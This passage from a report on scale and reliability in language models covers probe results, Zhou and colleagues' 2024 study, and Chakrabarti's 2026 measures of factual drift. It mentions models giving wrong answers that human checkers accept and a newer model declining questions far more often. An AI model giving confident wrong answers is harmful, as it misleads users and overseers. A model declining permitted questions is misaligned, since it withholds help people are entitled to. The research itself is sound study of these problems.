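The gap between a model's answers and what a probe can read inside it doesn't necessarily shrink with size, either. In the two redesigned letter-counting tasks by Acharya and colleagues, probes were right about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the models at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The probes had hundreds of labelled examples and the models had three, so the gap doesn't measure how much information the models failed to use.

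The best-known claim that larger models are less reliable comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, with 15 phrasings for each task. Larger models and those with further training gave more correct answers. But models with further training also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave wrong answers instead. Even the strongest models failed on some questions that people found easy, and human checkers often accepted wrong answers.

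The result is now mainly of historical interest because the newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or advanced reasoning. Much of the early models' avoidance was text that did not answer the question, which is little evidence of caution. Later models can decline much more often, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the audit by Topaz and colleagues.

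Chakrabarti revived the claim in 2026 by measuring how factual answers get worse from beginning to end. On one set of questions, 63.0 percent of the claims at the start of an answer were unsupported for the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with 11.1 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. By the end, the share had risen by 14 percent of its starting value in the small model and by 153 percent in the large one, implying final rates of about 72 and 28 percent. The larger model therefore got worse faster but was still much more accurate. A test of long lists of quotations should record where in the list each invented quotation appears, and report the actual rates along with the relative change.
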